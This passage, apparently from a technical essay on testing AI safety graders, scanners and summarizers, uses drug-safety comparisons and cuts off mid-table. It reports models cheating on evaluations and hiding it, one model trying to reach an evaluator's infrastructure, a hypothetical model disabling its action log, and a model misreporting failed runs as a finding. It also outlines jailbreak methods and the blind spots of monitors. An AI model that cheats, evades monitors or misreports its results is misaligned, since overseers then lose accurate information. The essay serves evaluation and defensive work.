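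Averaging the three ratings may have discarded some detections. If a reviewer model that flags nothing counts as zero, a case that one model rates 10 and the other two miss will average 3.3 and be excluded. Averaging makes sense for a published count, but a triage scanner should probably forward any case that even one reviewer model rates highly.

Later work suggests earlier searches missed some cheating. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used a different search method and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 percent. They say this is about four times earlier estimates, including CAISI's. The comparison is loose, since the two groups may not have searched the same runs, and CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs, not just successful ones.

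### What 300 clean transcripts can show

Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 200 of the flagged transcripts contain serious incidents. The reviewers now know that 20 percent of the flags are right, but they don't know the scanner's recall (also called sensitivity), which depends on how many incidents are in the 99,000 unflagged transcripts. They read 300 of those at random and find no serious incidents.

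This sounds reassuring, but it proves little. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contain incidents, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the incident rate p at which the chance of finding no incidents in n transcripts falls to 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean transcripts the bound is 1 percent, so the 99,000 unflagged transcripts could contain up to 990 incidents. The scanner may have found only 200 of 1,190 incidents, a recall of 17 percent.

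| Clean transcripts read | Missed incidents could number | Recall could be as low as | Reading time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 990 | 17% | 8 weeks |
| 1,000 | 297 | 40% | 6 months |
| 3,000 | 99 | 67% | 18 months |
| 14,850 | 20 | 91% | more than 7 years |

(The exact figure for the last row is about a tenth lower, because the sample is a sizable fraction of all the unflagged transcripts.)

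The scanner's real recall could be 100 percent in every row, because a sample of 300 can't distinguish a nearly perfect scanner from a very poor one. The bounds in the table also hold only if the readers recognize every incident they see. If they recognize only 80 percent, the bound in the first row rises to about 1,240 missed incidents.

Finding one incident in a sample of 300 would suggest about 330 missed incidents and a recall of 38 percent, though the true figures could be much higher or lower. A modest sample can therefore strongly suggest that a scanner is bad, but it can't show that one is good.

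### Stratified samples, known cases and a second scanner

Few evaluators can spend seven years reading clean transcripts, but there are cheaper ways to learn about a scanner's misses.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the unflagged transcripts into groups and reads more from the suspicious ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that succeeded in surprisingly few steps, runs that nearly reached a length limit, and models that solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. Suppose 5,000 of the 99,000 transcripts look suspicious. If reviewers spend 600 hours reading 600 of them and find 12 incidents, the group probably contains about 100, so the scanner's recall is at best around two thirds. But if the reviewers find nothing, they still know very little about the other 94,000 transcripts. Even if they read 300 of those and found no incidents, the group could still contain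 as many as 940.

Seeding is more efficient than random sampling. The evaluator mixes transcripts containing known incidents into the material and counts how many the scanner flags. If it flags 95 of 100, the 95 percent interval for its recall on such cases runs from about 89 to 98 percent. Establishing this by random sampling would require reading thousands of transcripts that the scanner had not flagged. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly tested a language model monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how often it missed such behavior. AISI still describes its results as lower bounds.

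They are right to be cautious, because an incident becomes a known case only after someone notices it. Suppose a fifth of real incidents are of a kind nobody has noticed before, and the scanner catches none of them. Its real recall would be about 76 percent, but the seeded test would still measure 95 percent. Incidents that were found without a transcript scanner are especially useful as seeds. AISI describes one from a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

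Evaluators can estimate how many incidents a scanner misses by running a second scanner and checking how much their findings overlap. Suppose the first finds 200 real incidents, the second finds 150, and 120 are on both lists. The first scanner found 120 of the second's 150, which suggests a recall of 80 percent and a total of 250 incidents. Together the scanners found 230, so both missed about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

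The method assumes that an incident one scanner misses is no harder than average for the other. This is doubtful when both scanners are language models. If there are another 100 incidents that neither scanner can detect, the overlap and the estimate stay the same, but the first scanner's true recall is 57 percent. It helps if the second method is very different from the first, such as a program that lists every network connection to an unapproved address. Asking the model under test is not a good substitute. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

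Unknown recall also makes it harder to compare models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of cases. If AISI's monitor caught 70 percent of that model's attempts, the real rate would be about 20 percent. The monitor reads reasoning and actions, but AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have missed more of their attempts than of the other models' attempts.

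### Three kinds of error in a summary

Suppose that in three of 200 sessions, a model under test switched off a log of its own actions, and that in two of those it had instructions to leave the log alone. A summary for the safety committee could go wrong in different ways:

- An unsupported claim is a statement that the source does not back up. For example, the summary might say that the model later switched the log back on, when no transcript shows this.
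- An omission leaves out something that the reader needed for the decision. The summary might list 14 minor findings and never mention the log.
- Changed emphasis gives the wrong impression without a false statement or a missing fact. The summary might say that the model "left monitoring in place in 98.5 percent of sessions" and add the exceptions in a subordinate clause.

Every summary leaves something out, so the evaluator has to decide which facts are critical before seeing the model's summary. Otherwise it is too easy to conclude that whatever is missing didn't matter.

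Common automatic scores are poor at detecting important omissions. ROUGE, for example, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If a summary leaves out one 15-word sentence from a 300-word reference, it loses about 5 percent of the overlap, whether the sentence was about file formats or a sandbox escape.

### Planted facts and traced claims

A test for omissions could work like this:

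1. Collect 40 sets of transcripts and reviewers' notes, of the size and kind that the summarizer will handle in real use.
2. Plant five critical facts in each set, 200 in all, taken from real incidents where possible. Put some near the beginning, some deep in the middle and some at the end, and surround some of them with good news.
3. Run the summarizer with its normal prompt and length limit.
4. Have people who did not write the prompt look for each fact in the summary and mark it as present, weakened or missing.
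5. Compare the results with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, overall and for each position and type of fact.

A fact's position in the transcript matters because language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts, which Dubois and colleagues mention as a problem for scanners. Suppose a summary test checks 200 facts and finds 184 present, ten weakened and six missing. If five of the six missing facts were in the middle of long transcripts, the summarizer isn't ready for long transcripts, even though its overall omission rate is only 3 percent.

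Even a perfect result would leave some risk. By the rule of three, finding all 200 facts gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent for the omission rate. If a real evaluation has ten critical findings and the summarizer has a 1.5 percent chance of omitting each, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one will be missing. Planted facts also tend to be clearer than real ones, because whoever plants them wants to be sure they count. A real finding may be spread over three transcripts that each look harmless alone.

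To find unsupported claims, a reviewer works from the summary back to the source, splitting the summary into separate claims and looking for the passage that supports each one. Checking 25 claims at two minutes each takes 50 minutes, and it is faster if the summarizer has to cite message numbers. Dubois and colleagues recommend the same requirement for scanners, which sometimes report content that is clearly not there. A citation can point to a real passage that doesn't support the claim, so a reviewer still has to read the passage. NIST has a project to automate part of this work with language model judges, which would themselves need testing. The judges check agents' outputs against trusted documents and record the supporting evidence.

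Tracing a summary's claims to the source cannot reveal omissions, so an evaluator also needs to test for those. Neither test fully checks the summary's emphasis, which depends on the impression readers form. The evaluator could give the source material to one group of experts and the summary to another, and ask both whether they would release the model. If eight of ten experts who read the source would delay the release but only three of ten who read the summary would, the summary has changed the decision. Recruiting two groups of experts is expensive, so this is probably only worth doing for summaries that a release decision depends on.

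In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe tests at the FDA of how well models extract safety concepts from reports of drug side effects. Extraction is a narrower task than summarizing, but a model that fails to recognize a fact is unlikely to include it in a summary. Llama 4, a general-purpose language model given no examples, had an F1 score of 0.42 on the FDA's drug reports, compared with 0.54 for a small model trained for the task. On vaccine reports, the scores were 0.31 and 0.53.

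These scores are lower than they would be for a summary, because the test also required the models to mark where each phrase begins and ends, and some of Llama 4's errors were wrong positions. Llama 4 is also old by late 2026. The paper presents the results as an illustration, not a definitive comparison. But it does warn that language model summaries can miss key information and so distort how people interpret a safety signal (a sign that a drug may be causing harm).

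### How drug-safety staff handle the same problem

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting and understanding the harmful effects of medicines. Its staff receive very large numbers of reports from patients, doctors and companies, many with long free-text narratives. Much like evaluators working through transcripts, they have to find the important reports and combine them into an account that someone can act on.

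The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists pharmacovigilance triage and screening the scientific literature for side effects among the uses of AI in the European network of regulators. In 2025, the network also collected 61 further ideas for using AI. It plans to support those that involve drafting, summarizing or quality checks with a shared collection of "validated and reusable prompts". A shared prompt could save a lot of repeated testing, but the evidence that it works would cover only the models and documents used in the test.

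The main international guidance is *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, which the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published in December 2025. Much like the FDA's credibility draft, it bases the level of human oversight on how much harm an error could do and whether the AI works unchecked. A triage scanner works unchecked on the transcripts it does not flag, so an evaluator who claims to have "a human in the loop" is describing only the flagged ones.

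CIOMS also says that developers may need to enrich test sets with rare events. Like results on seeded transcripts, results on an enriched set may not carry over to real conditions, so CIOMS asks for special care to make sure they do. It also wants people to look beyond the numbers and examine representative examples of correct and incorrect output. This could show an evaluator, for example, that a scanner's misses all involve one type of tool.

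Wu and colleagues conclude that full automation is not yet feasible and that people should keep the final decision. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, likewise finds that language models are better suited to supervised support than to working alone. It also finds them more reliable at constrained extraction than at open-ended interpretation.

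Wu and colleagues favor small specialized models and fixed rules, coordinated by a language model, for well-defined jobs such as finding duplicate reports or missing fields. Evaluators could borrow this design to prevent some omissions. Ordinary code can list every session in which an agent disabled a log or contacted an unapproved address, if the environment records these events. The pipeline could then insert that list into the committee's summary regardless of what the language model writes.

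A single miss can matter more in an AI evaluation than in drug safety, because one transcript out of 100,000 may be the only record of a model escaping its sandbox. When a drug causes a side effect in many patients, several of them may report it, so a report that triage ranks too low is often not the only evidence. Drug-safety staff have also used statistical methods for decades to look for patterns across whole databases of reports, and these can detect a problem even if nobody read the individual narratives closely.

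## Inputs outside the tested range and graders related to the model they grade

The tablet inspector's acceptance test relies on the company being able to describe in advance what will pass under the camera, and on the tablets not changing in response to the camera. The factory can take both for granted. A glossier coating may confuse the software, but suppliers don't develop coatings by checking which cracks the software misses.

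The draft Annex 22 depends on the data in use resembling the test data. PIC/S wants the description of inputs to include likely errors and biases in the data, and wants the test to show that the model performs well on new data "from the intended use". If the data in use differ from the test data, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, the test results may not apply.

In safety evaluations, evaluators deliberately use strange prompts to push the model under test into behavior nobody has seen, so they cannot describe all its outputs beforehand. The outputs can also adapt to the grader. Some attacks use a grader's scores to decide what to try next. Training a model on a grader's scores also pushes its outputs toward what the grader scores highly, but more slowly.

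### Graders on jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack works, usually according to a grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from researchers in Munich and Montreal, tests whether graders can support such comparisons under three kinds of shift:

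- Attack shift: an attack can distort the output, so that it no longer looks like the harmful answers the grader learned to recognize.
- Model shift: a grader tested on one model's answers may do worse on another model's style.
- Data shift: some topics are harder to grade than others. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

The researchers tried 100 of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark on four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used five methods. In direct prompting, they sent the plain request repeatedly. GCG adds a string of odd characters and adjusts it until the model starts to agree. GCG-REINFORCE also adjusts the string to raise a grader's score. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the text and keeps the output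 that a grader rates most harmful.

The StrongREJECT grader screened the outputs, and people labeled 6,642 of those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (a refusal with an explanation) to 5 (full compliance) and counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 outputs themselves, and hired labelers who had passed a ten-question quiz labeled the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 95 percent of the time.

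The researchers then ran four other graders on 2,746 of the outputs, chosen so that half of those for each combination of model and attack were harmful. Many of the results were close to the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing. With direct prompting, the HarmBench benchmark's classifier correctly graded 45 percent of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. No attack was hardest to grade for every model, so an evaluator couldn't fix the problem with one correction per attack.

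Changing the threshold at which a grader calls an output harmful did not help much either. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, one grader, JailJudge, gave a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Chance is 50 percent.

These errors changed which attack looked best. In one example, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people confirmed. People also did not judge the outputs to be more harmful as the attacks progressed. The researchers point out that their screening probably removed most refusals from the early stages, which would hide some of any increase in harmfulness.

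### What the near-chance result covers

The study measured near-chance accuracy only on outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so its title shouldn't be read as saying that graders are right half the time overall. The researchers left out the easy cases because labeling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are refusals that any grader labels correctly, and a grader is right on 55 percent of the other 1,000. Its accuracy on all 10,000 is 95.5 percent. The high agreement that earlier studies reported and the near-chance accuracy in this one could therefore both be correct. The 1,000 difficult outputs matter more, though, because they largely determine the attack success rate.

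The screening also pulls the results toward 50 percent. StrongREJECT itself would score 50 percent on the balanced set, because it labeled every output harmful and half of them were. Any grader that makes similar mistakes will score close to that, even if it is much better than chance on unscreened outputs.

The study left out harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, which is a more serious gap for safety work. The results show how the other four graders handle outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, but provide almost no evidence about how they handle harmful outputs it didn't flag. Multiplying an attack success rate by the share of confirmed flags has the same limitation, since this can only lower the rate. The corrections described earlier for a grader's error rates also account for misses, but they need labels for unflagged outputs.

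All four graders were specialized classifiers from 2024 or earlier, and one was built on Llama 2. A current general-purpose model with a careful rubric might do much better. The human labelers may also have used a different definition of harmful from the one the classifiers were built to detect, because they labeled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote would not run.

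The paper contradicts itself in several places. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but only the first matches the two batches of labeling. It reports 1,437 outputs (78 percent) as harmful and 5,205 (22 percent) as harmless, so the percentages are evidently swapped. If the counts are right, people confirmed fewer than one in four of StrongREJECT's flags. The paper gives the average accuracy before the researchers removed difficult requests as both 57 and 53 percent. It also describes PAIR as using feedback from a grader but lists it among the attacks that don't. These errors don't overturn the main finding, but an evaluator shouldn't use the exact figures to correct other results.

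The researchers offer a subset of 41 requests on which the graders averaged 70 percent accuracy. They chose these requests based on the graders' accuracy on the same data, so accuracy on new outputs will probably be lower. Leaving out the other 59 also changes what the benchmark measures, and the hard-to-grade topics may include some of the most dangerous ones.

### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

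Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its attempts. This rule turns a small false-alarm rate into a large error. If a grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose a model never complies with any of 100 harmful requests, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. The grader's specificity is then 99.9 percent, far better than the completion grader's 95 percent.

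| Attempts per request | Requests wrongly counted as jailbroken, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 on average |
| 100 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | about 63 |
| 10,000 | virtually all |

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of a false alarm. In practice, some requests will produce many false alarms and others few, so the totals may be lower. An attack designed to get a high score from the grader would raise them again.

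If each request is attempted 10,000 times, the grader would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million to wrongly count fewer than one request in 100. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three million harmless outputs with no false alarms. No evaluator can label that many outputs by hand, so an acceptance test cannot show that a grader is good enough for this use on its own.

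People can instead check the flagged outputs before counting them. At one false alarm per 1,000 attempts, a million attempts produce about 1,000 false alarms, which take roughly 17 hours to read at a minute each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. That makes it more likely that at least one is genuine, but if the model always refuses a particular request, every flag for it is a false alarm, so someone still has to read the flagged outputs.

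Outputs that adapt to a grader can make a model look better than it is. In a release decision, this is more dangerous than false alarms, which make the model look worse than it is. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98 percent. It also cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which optimized attacks made the grader pass every harmful output. Even if the developer doesn't intend it, a model may well learn to apologize if the grader is lenient toward apologetic answers and its scores influence training.

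### Stress tests with altered inputs

Since evaluators cannot list every input in advance, they can at least alter the ones they have and see whether the grader's verdict changes when it should. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a free tool from RAND that automates this. Starting from labeled examples, it has a language model produce several kinds of variant:

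- The answer now breaks the rubric, or stops breaking it, while the topic and structure stay the same. The grader should change its verdict.
- The layout changes through blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, but the words stay the same. The verdict should not change.
- The wording changes but the meaning does not.
- The answer becomes longer or shorter with the same content.
- In the transcript of an agent, a few messages change so that the agent now violates the rubric, or no longer does.

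Another language model checks the variants, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The transcripts meant to contain new violations needed the most human work. People had to edit 14 of the 16, mainly because the safety training of the model that wrote them interfered. Evaluators should plan for this editing, since subtle violations are the most useful test cases and the hardest to generate.

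Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four graders and four benchmarks. On HarmBench, the graders gave the expected label for an average of 72 percent of paraphrased answers but only 50 to 62 percent of answers with a new layout. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, they did worse on paraphrases (57.5 percent) than on layout changes (72.5 to 82.5 percent). So a grader's weakness on one benchmark doesn't predict its weakness on another.

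Results for agent transcripts are closer to most current safety evaluations:

| Grader | Violations missed | Acceptable transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

With 16 transcripts of each type, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from about 11 to 59 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from about 2 to 38 percent for GPT-4o. These intervals are too wide to rank the graders. The other benchmarks had similar sample sizes.

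The tool also compares each verdict with the expected label, so a grader that was already wrong about the original answer will usually fail the layout test too. To measure the effect of layout, an evaluator should compare the grader's verdicts on the original and altered answers. For the completion grader, the evaluator could take the 200 false claims from the acceptance test and change only the layout of the tool results. If the grader catches 180 of the originals and 150 of the altered versions, its verdicts depend on layout, and its 90 percent sensitivity won't hold for a model that formats its work differently.

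### Disagreement across criteria and languages

Inputs can also fall outside a grader's tested range without any attack, for example when a user writes in Hindi or asks about a mortgage. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues examined this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026). They had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 about violence, crime and similar topics. They translated everything from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six graders then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave warnings.

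The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows more than two raters. Alpha ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French for judgments of whether responses about violence were safe. It was slightly below zero in every language for judgments of whether regulated advice was safe, although the graders gave the same answer 74 to 79 percent of the time. Most graders called nearly all of the advice safe, so they would often have agreed by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

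That disagreement is about what "safe" means, so more labels would not settle it. An evaluator has to decide whether confident financial advice without a disclaimer counts as unsafe, and put the decision in the rubric. Agreement was higher on questions about visible features of the text. On whether a response about violence was a refusal, alpha was around 0.9 in all six languages.

Individual graders also changed their verdicts between languages. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a response in Hindi unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe although it lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that this grader was generally better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting what was missing, which would be a serious weakness in a summarizer.

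The study has no human reference labels, so it can show that graders disagree but not which of them is right. Machine translation may have changed the meaning of some responses. For regulated advice, the published agreement figures for French and Farsi are identical in all six categories, so one set is probably a copying error. Even so, the results justify the ban on using the completion grader for transcripts in other languages. To lift the ban, an evaluator needs labeled transcripts and an acceptance criterion for each new language.

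### Keeping test data away from developers

All these tests assume that the grader has not seen the answers. To ensure this, section 6 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22 would require a company to collect its test data after training has ended or set them aside before training begins. Developers must never have had access to data that were set aside. The test data stay in one protected place with no copies elsewhere, and an audit trail records who opened or changed them. People who have seen the test data should not work on training the same model. If a company is too small for that, they may do so only together with a colleague who has not seen the data.

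An evaluator who buys access to a language model cannot see the vendor's training data, and so cannot check whether they include the test items or, as Drapeau points out, documents that are functionally identical to them. Such overlap is called contamination, and it means that a test may measure the model's memory instead of its ability to judge new cases. HarmBench is an obvious risk because researchers have used it for years and discussed its contents widely.

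Even fresh transcripts from a new model under test, the remedy suggested earlier, are hard to keep private. Running the grader on them sends a copy to the vendor's servers, outside protected storage, so the evaluator needs a contract that bars the vendor from keeping the data or training on it. If the same company makes the grader and the model under test, that contract is with itself, and an outside reader has to trust the company's internal controls.

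The other half of section 6 concerns the evaluator's own staff, so the evaluator can fully control it. Developing a grader largely means writing its prompt and rubric, and whoever writes them should not see the acceptance transcripts. In a team of three, the rule about working in pairs may be the only practical option. To check older test sets for contamination, the evaluator can rewrite published items with new names, numbers and settings. A grader that scores 95 percent on the originals and 80 percent on equally difficult rewrites was probably trained on the originals.

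Section 6 covers the independence of the test data from the grader, but it has no rule about the grader's independence from what it inspects, presumably because a camera that inspects tablets is unrelated to the tablets. AI developers, however, often grade a new model with another model from the same family.

### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own model's outputs more favorably than other graders do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) reported a test in which eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model favored its own answers, including models with some of the weakest. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did (95 percent interval, 1.18 to 1.26). Neither the quality of the answers nor knowledge of who wrote them explained the effect.

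Preference for related models is harder to measure, because a grader may often choose its own family's answers simply because they are good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that a grader's preference rate can be badly misleading unless it is compared with other graders' rates. They had graders from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers, with no model grading its own work. The Yi and Qwen graders each chose their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more often than the other graders did. Without that comparison, the Yi grader looked unbiased and the Qwen grader looked heavily biased. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the Yi grader preferred them in 49.7 percent of comparisons, while the other graders did so in 42.1 percent. The Qwen grader preferred Qwen's answers 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for the other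 graders.

The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human preferences, although the two people whose labels they used agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Graders may favor models from their own family partly because the text is familiar. Each word or word fragment in an answer was, on average, about twice as predictable to a grader from the same family as to one from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the effect, but if graders do favor text they find predictable, they may also favor unrelated models trained on similar text. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that graders favored models that behave like them.

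Other results are more reassuring. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters grade the same stories and found that they favored their own character or family only slightly. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, uses a panel of three models to grade responses, including their own. The paper repeated the analysis with each grader alone and with an equally weighted panel, and the comparisons between models stayed much the same. This is the only one of these studies about safety verdicts, and it suggests that graders' preferences matter less when they apply a clear rubric for serious harm than when they judge which answer is better. These checks cannot rule out a leniency that all three graders share.

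A related grader probably has more room for leniency when the work is open-ended, such as a research report. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own daily work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader from the same model family might well accept that misreading, and one that prefers its own family's drafts would be a poor choice for checking a safety summary.

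### Errors that graders share

Using a grader from another developer should prevent bias toward related models, but that grader can still overlook the same things a related one would. For each grader it tested, *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected the outputs that all the other graders had labeled wrongly. Graders that labeled 51 to 59 percent of all outputs correctly were right on only 17 to 30 percent of these. For some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

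Shared errors take away most of the benefit of a panel. Suppose three graders each miss 10 percent of violations and the majority decides. If their misses are unrelated, the panel misses only 2.8 percent. If all three miss the same 8 percent of violations and only their remaining misses are unrelated, the panel misses about 8.1 percent, which is little better than a single grader, though the evaluator pays for three. In the RAND tests on agent transcripts, the best panel of three had exactly the same error rates as the best single graders.

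A panel's results also depend on its members. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the members changed 18.5 percent of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. An evaluator who tries several panels and publishes results from only one could, even unintentionally, choose the one that favors the model under test.

A mixed panel is still useful for finding disagreements that a person should look into. Agreement among its graders should count for much less, because graders that miss the same problems also agree. The evaluator should publish each grader's rate alongside the panel's.

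### When the best grader is a sibling

A developer may object that its own newest model is the strongest grader it can get. It may also want to grade in-house because transcripts from an unreleased model are confidential. Using outside models can be impractical too: *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful material to commercial models often got the researchers' accounts suspended. A related model might be better at detecting the tested model's bad behavior. Garg cites experiments in which models predicted their own behavior better than other models could, but notes that a monitor with this advantage may share the tested model's blind spots.

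A more capable or more expensive model is not necessarily a better grader. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. In the RAND tests, Llama 4 Maverick generally did at least as well as the other three models and matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at about a twentieth of the cost, though the samples were very small.

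Whether a sibling model is an acceptable grader depends on the intended use. Suppose a sibling grader catches 85 percent of violations by its own family and 95 percent of those by other models, while an outside grader catches 75 percent of violations by any model. The sibling grader is better for finding dangerous outputs from the new model because it misses fewer. The outside grader is better for comparing the new model with a competitor's. If both models commit violations in 4 percent of transcripts and neither grader raises false alarms, the sibling grader reports 3.4 percent for the new model and 3.8 percent for the competitor's. The outside grader reports 3 percent for both, which is too low but correctly shows that the rates are equal.

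When a grader related to both models compares a new model with its predecessor, it may be lenient toward both, and much of the bias then cancels out. But less of it cancels if the grader is closer to one of them, which may happen, for example, if the grader and the new model share training data that the predecessor never had.

An evaluator can look for leniency without human labels by having two developers' graders each grade both developers' models. Here are hypothetical shares of transcripts flagged:

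| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's grader | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Developer B's grader | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Developer A's grader flags 0.6 points less than B's on A's model, and B's grader flags 0.2 points less than A's on B's model. The average, 0.4 points, estimates how lenient the graders are toward their own families. Averaging cancels out any difference in the graders' overall strictness. It doesn't establish which verdicts are right or detect leniency that both graders share toward one of the models.

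To measure a grader's leniency toward models from its own family, people have to read transcripts. They should read some transcripts on which the graders disagree and a random sample of those on which the graders agree, without knowing which model wrote them or what verdicts the graders gave. An evaluator needs about 190 known violations from each of the two models to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference between a grader catching 95 percent of one model's violations and 85 percent of the other's. Few evaluators have that many from a model that is about to be released. Those who don't should name the grader's developer next to the result and state that they have not measured the grader's leniency toward its own family.

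## Random variation in verdicts

Even a grader unrelated to the model under test may label the same transcript a false claim on one run and honest on another. The tablet inspector's software always returns the same verdict for the same image file. Language models lack this consistency, which is largely why the draft Annex 22 excludes them from critical uses.

### Sampling and server load

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a grader gives "harmful" a probability of 60 percent and "harmless" 40 percent, it will answer "harmful" in about six runs out of ten. Many graders also write some reasoning before the verdict, so a randomly picked word early in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict. A setting called temperature controls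 how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which ought to make every run identical.

In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

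A model can give different verdicts on the same input because of rounding combined with server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change a verdict when two tokens are almost tied for first.

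Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level programs that do these sums, called kernels, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62 percent longer. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

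The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed identical outputs slowed every other request in its batch and cut the server's total throughput by 56 percent. The paper proposes checking and redoing only the requests that need identical outputs. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for matrix multiplication. It instead uses scheduling and padding to avoid the changes in batch shape that make outputs vary.

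*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, which makes the software repeat its random choices, removes only the variation that comes from sampling. Numerical differences need a separate fix, which depends on the choice of kernels, the low-level routines that do the model's arithmetic. Evaluators who run an open-weight grader on their own machines can apply both fixes, and a run that takes 62 percent longer is still far cheaper than human labeling. Those who rent a grader from a vendor usually can't choose the kernels.

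### How often verdicts change

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge whether answers from ten models, including two of the judges, were better than a reference answer. Each judge judged every pair ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed model version. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed on two benchmarks.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
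|---|---|---|
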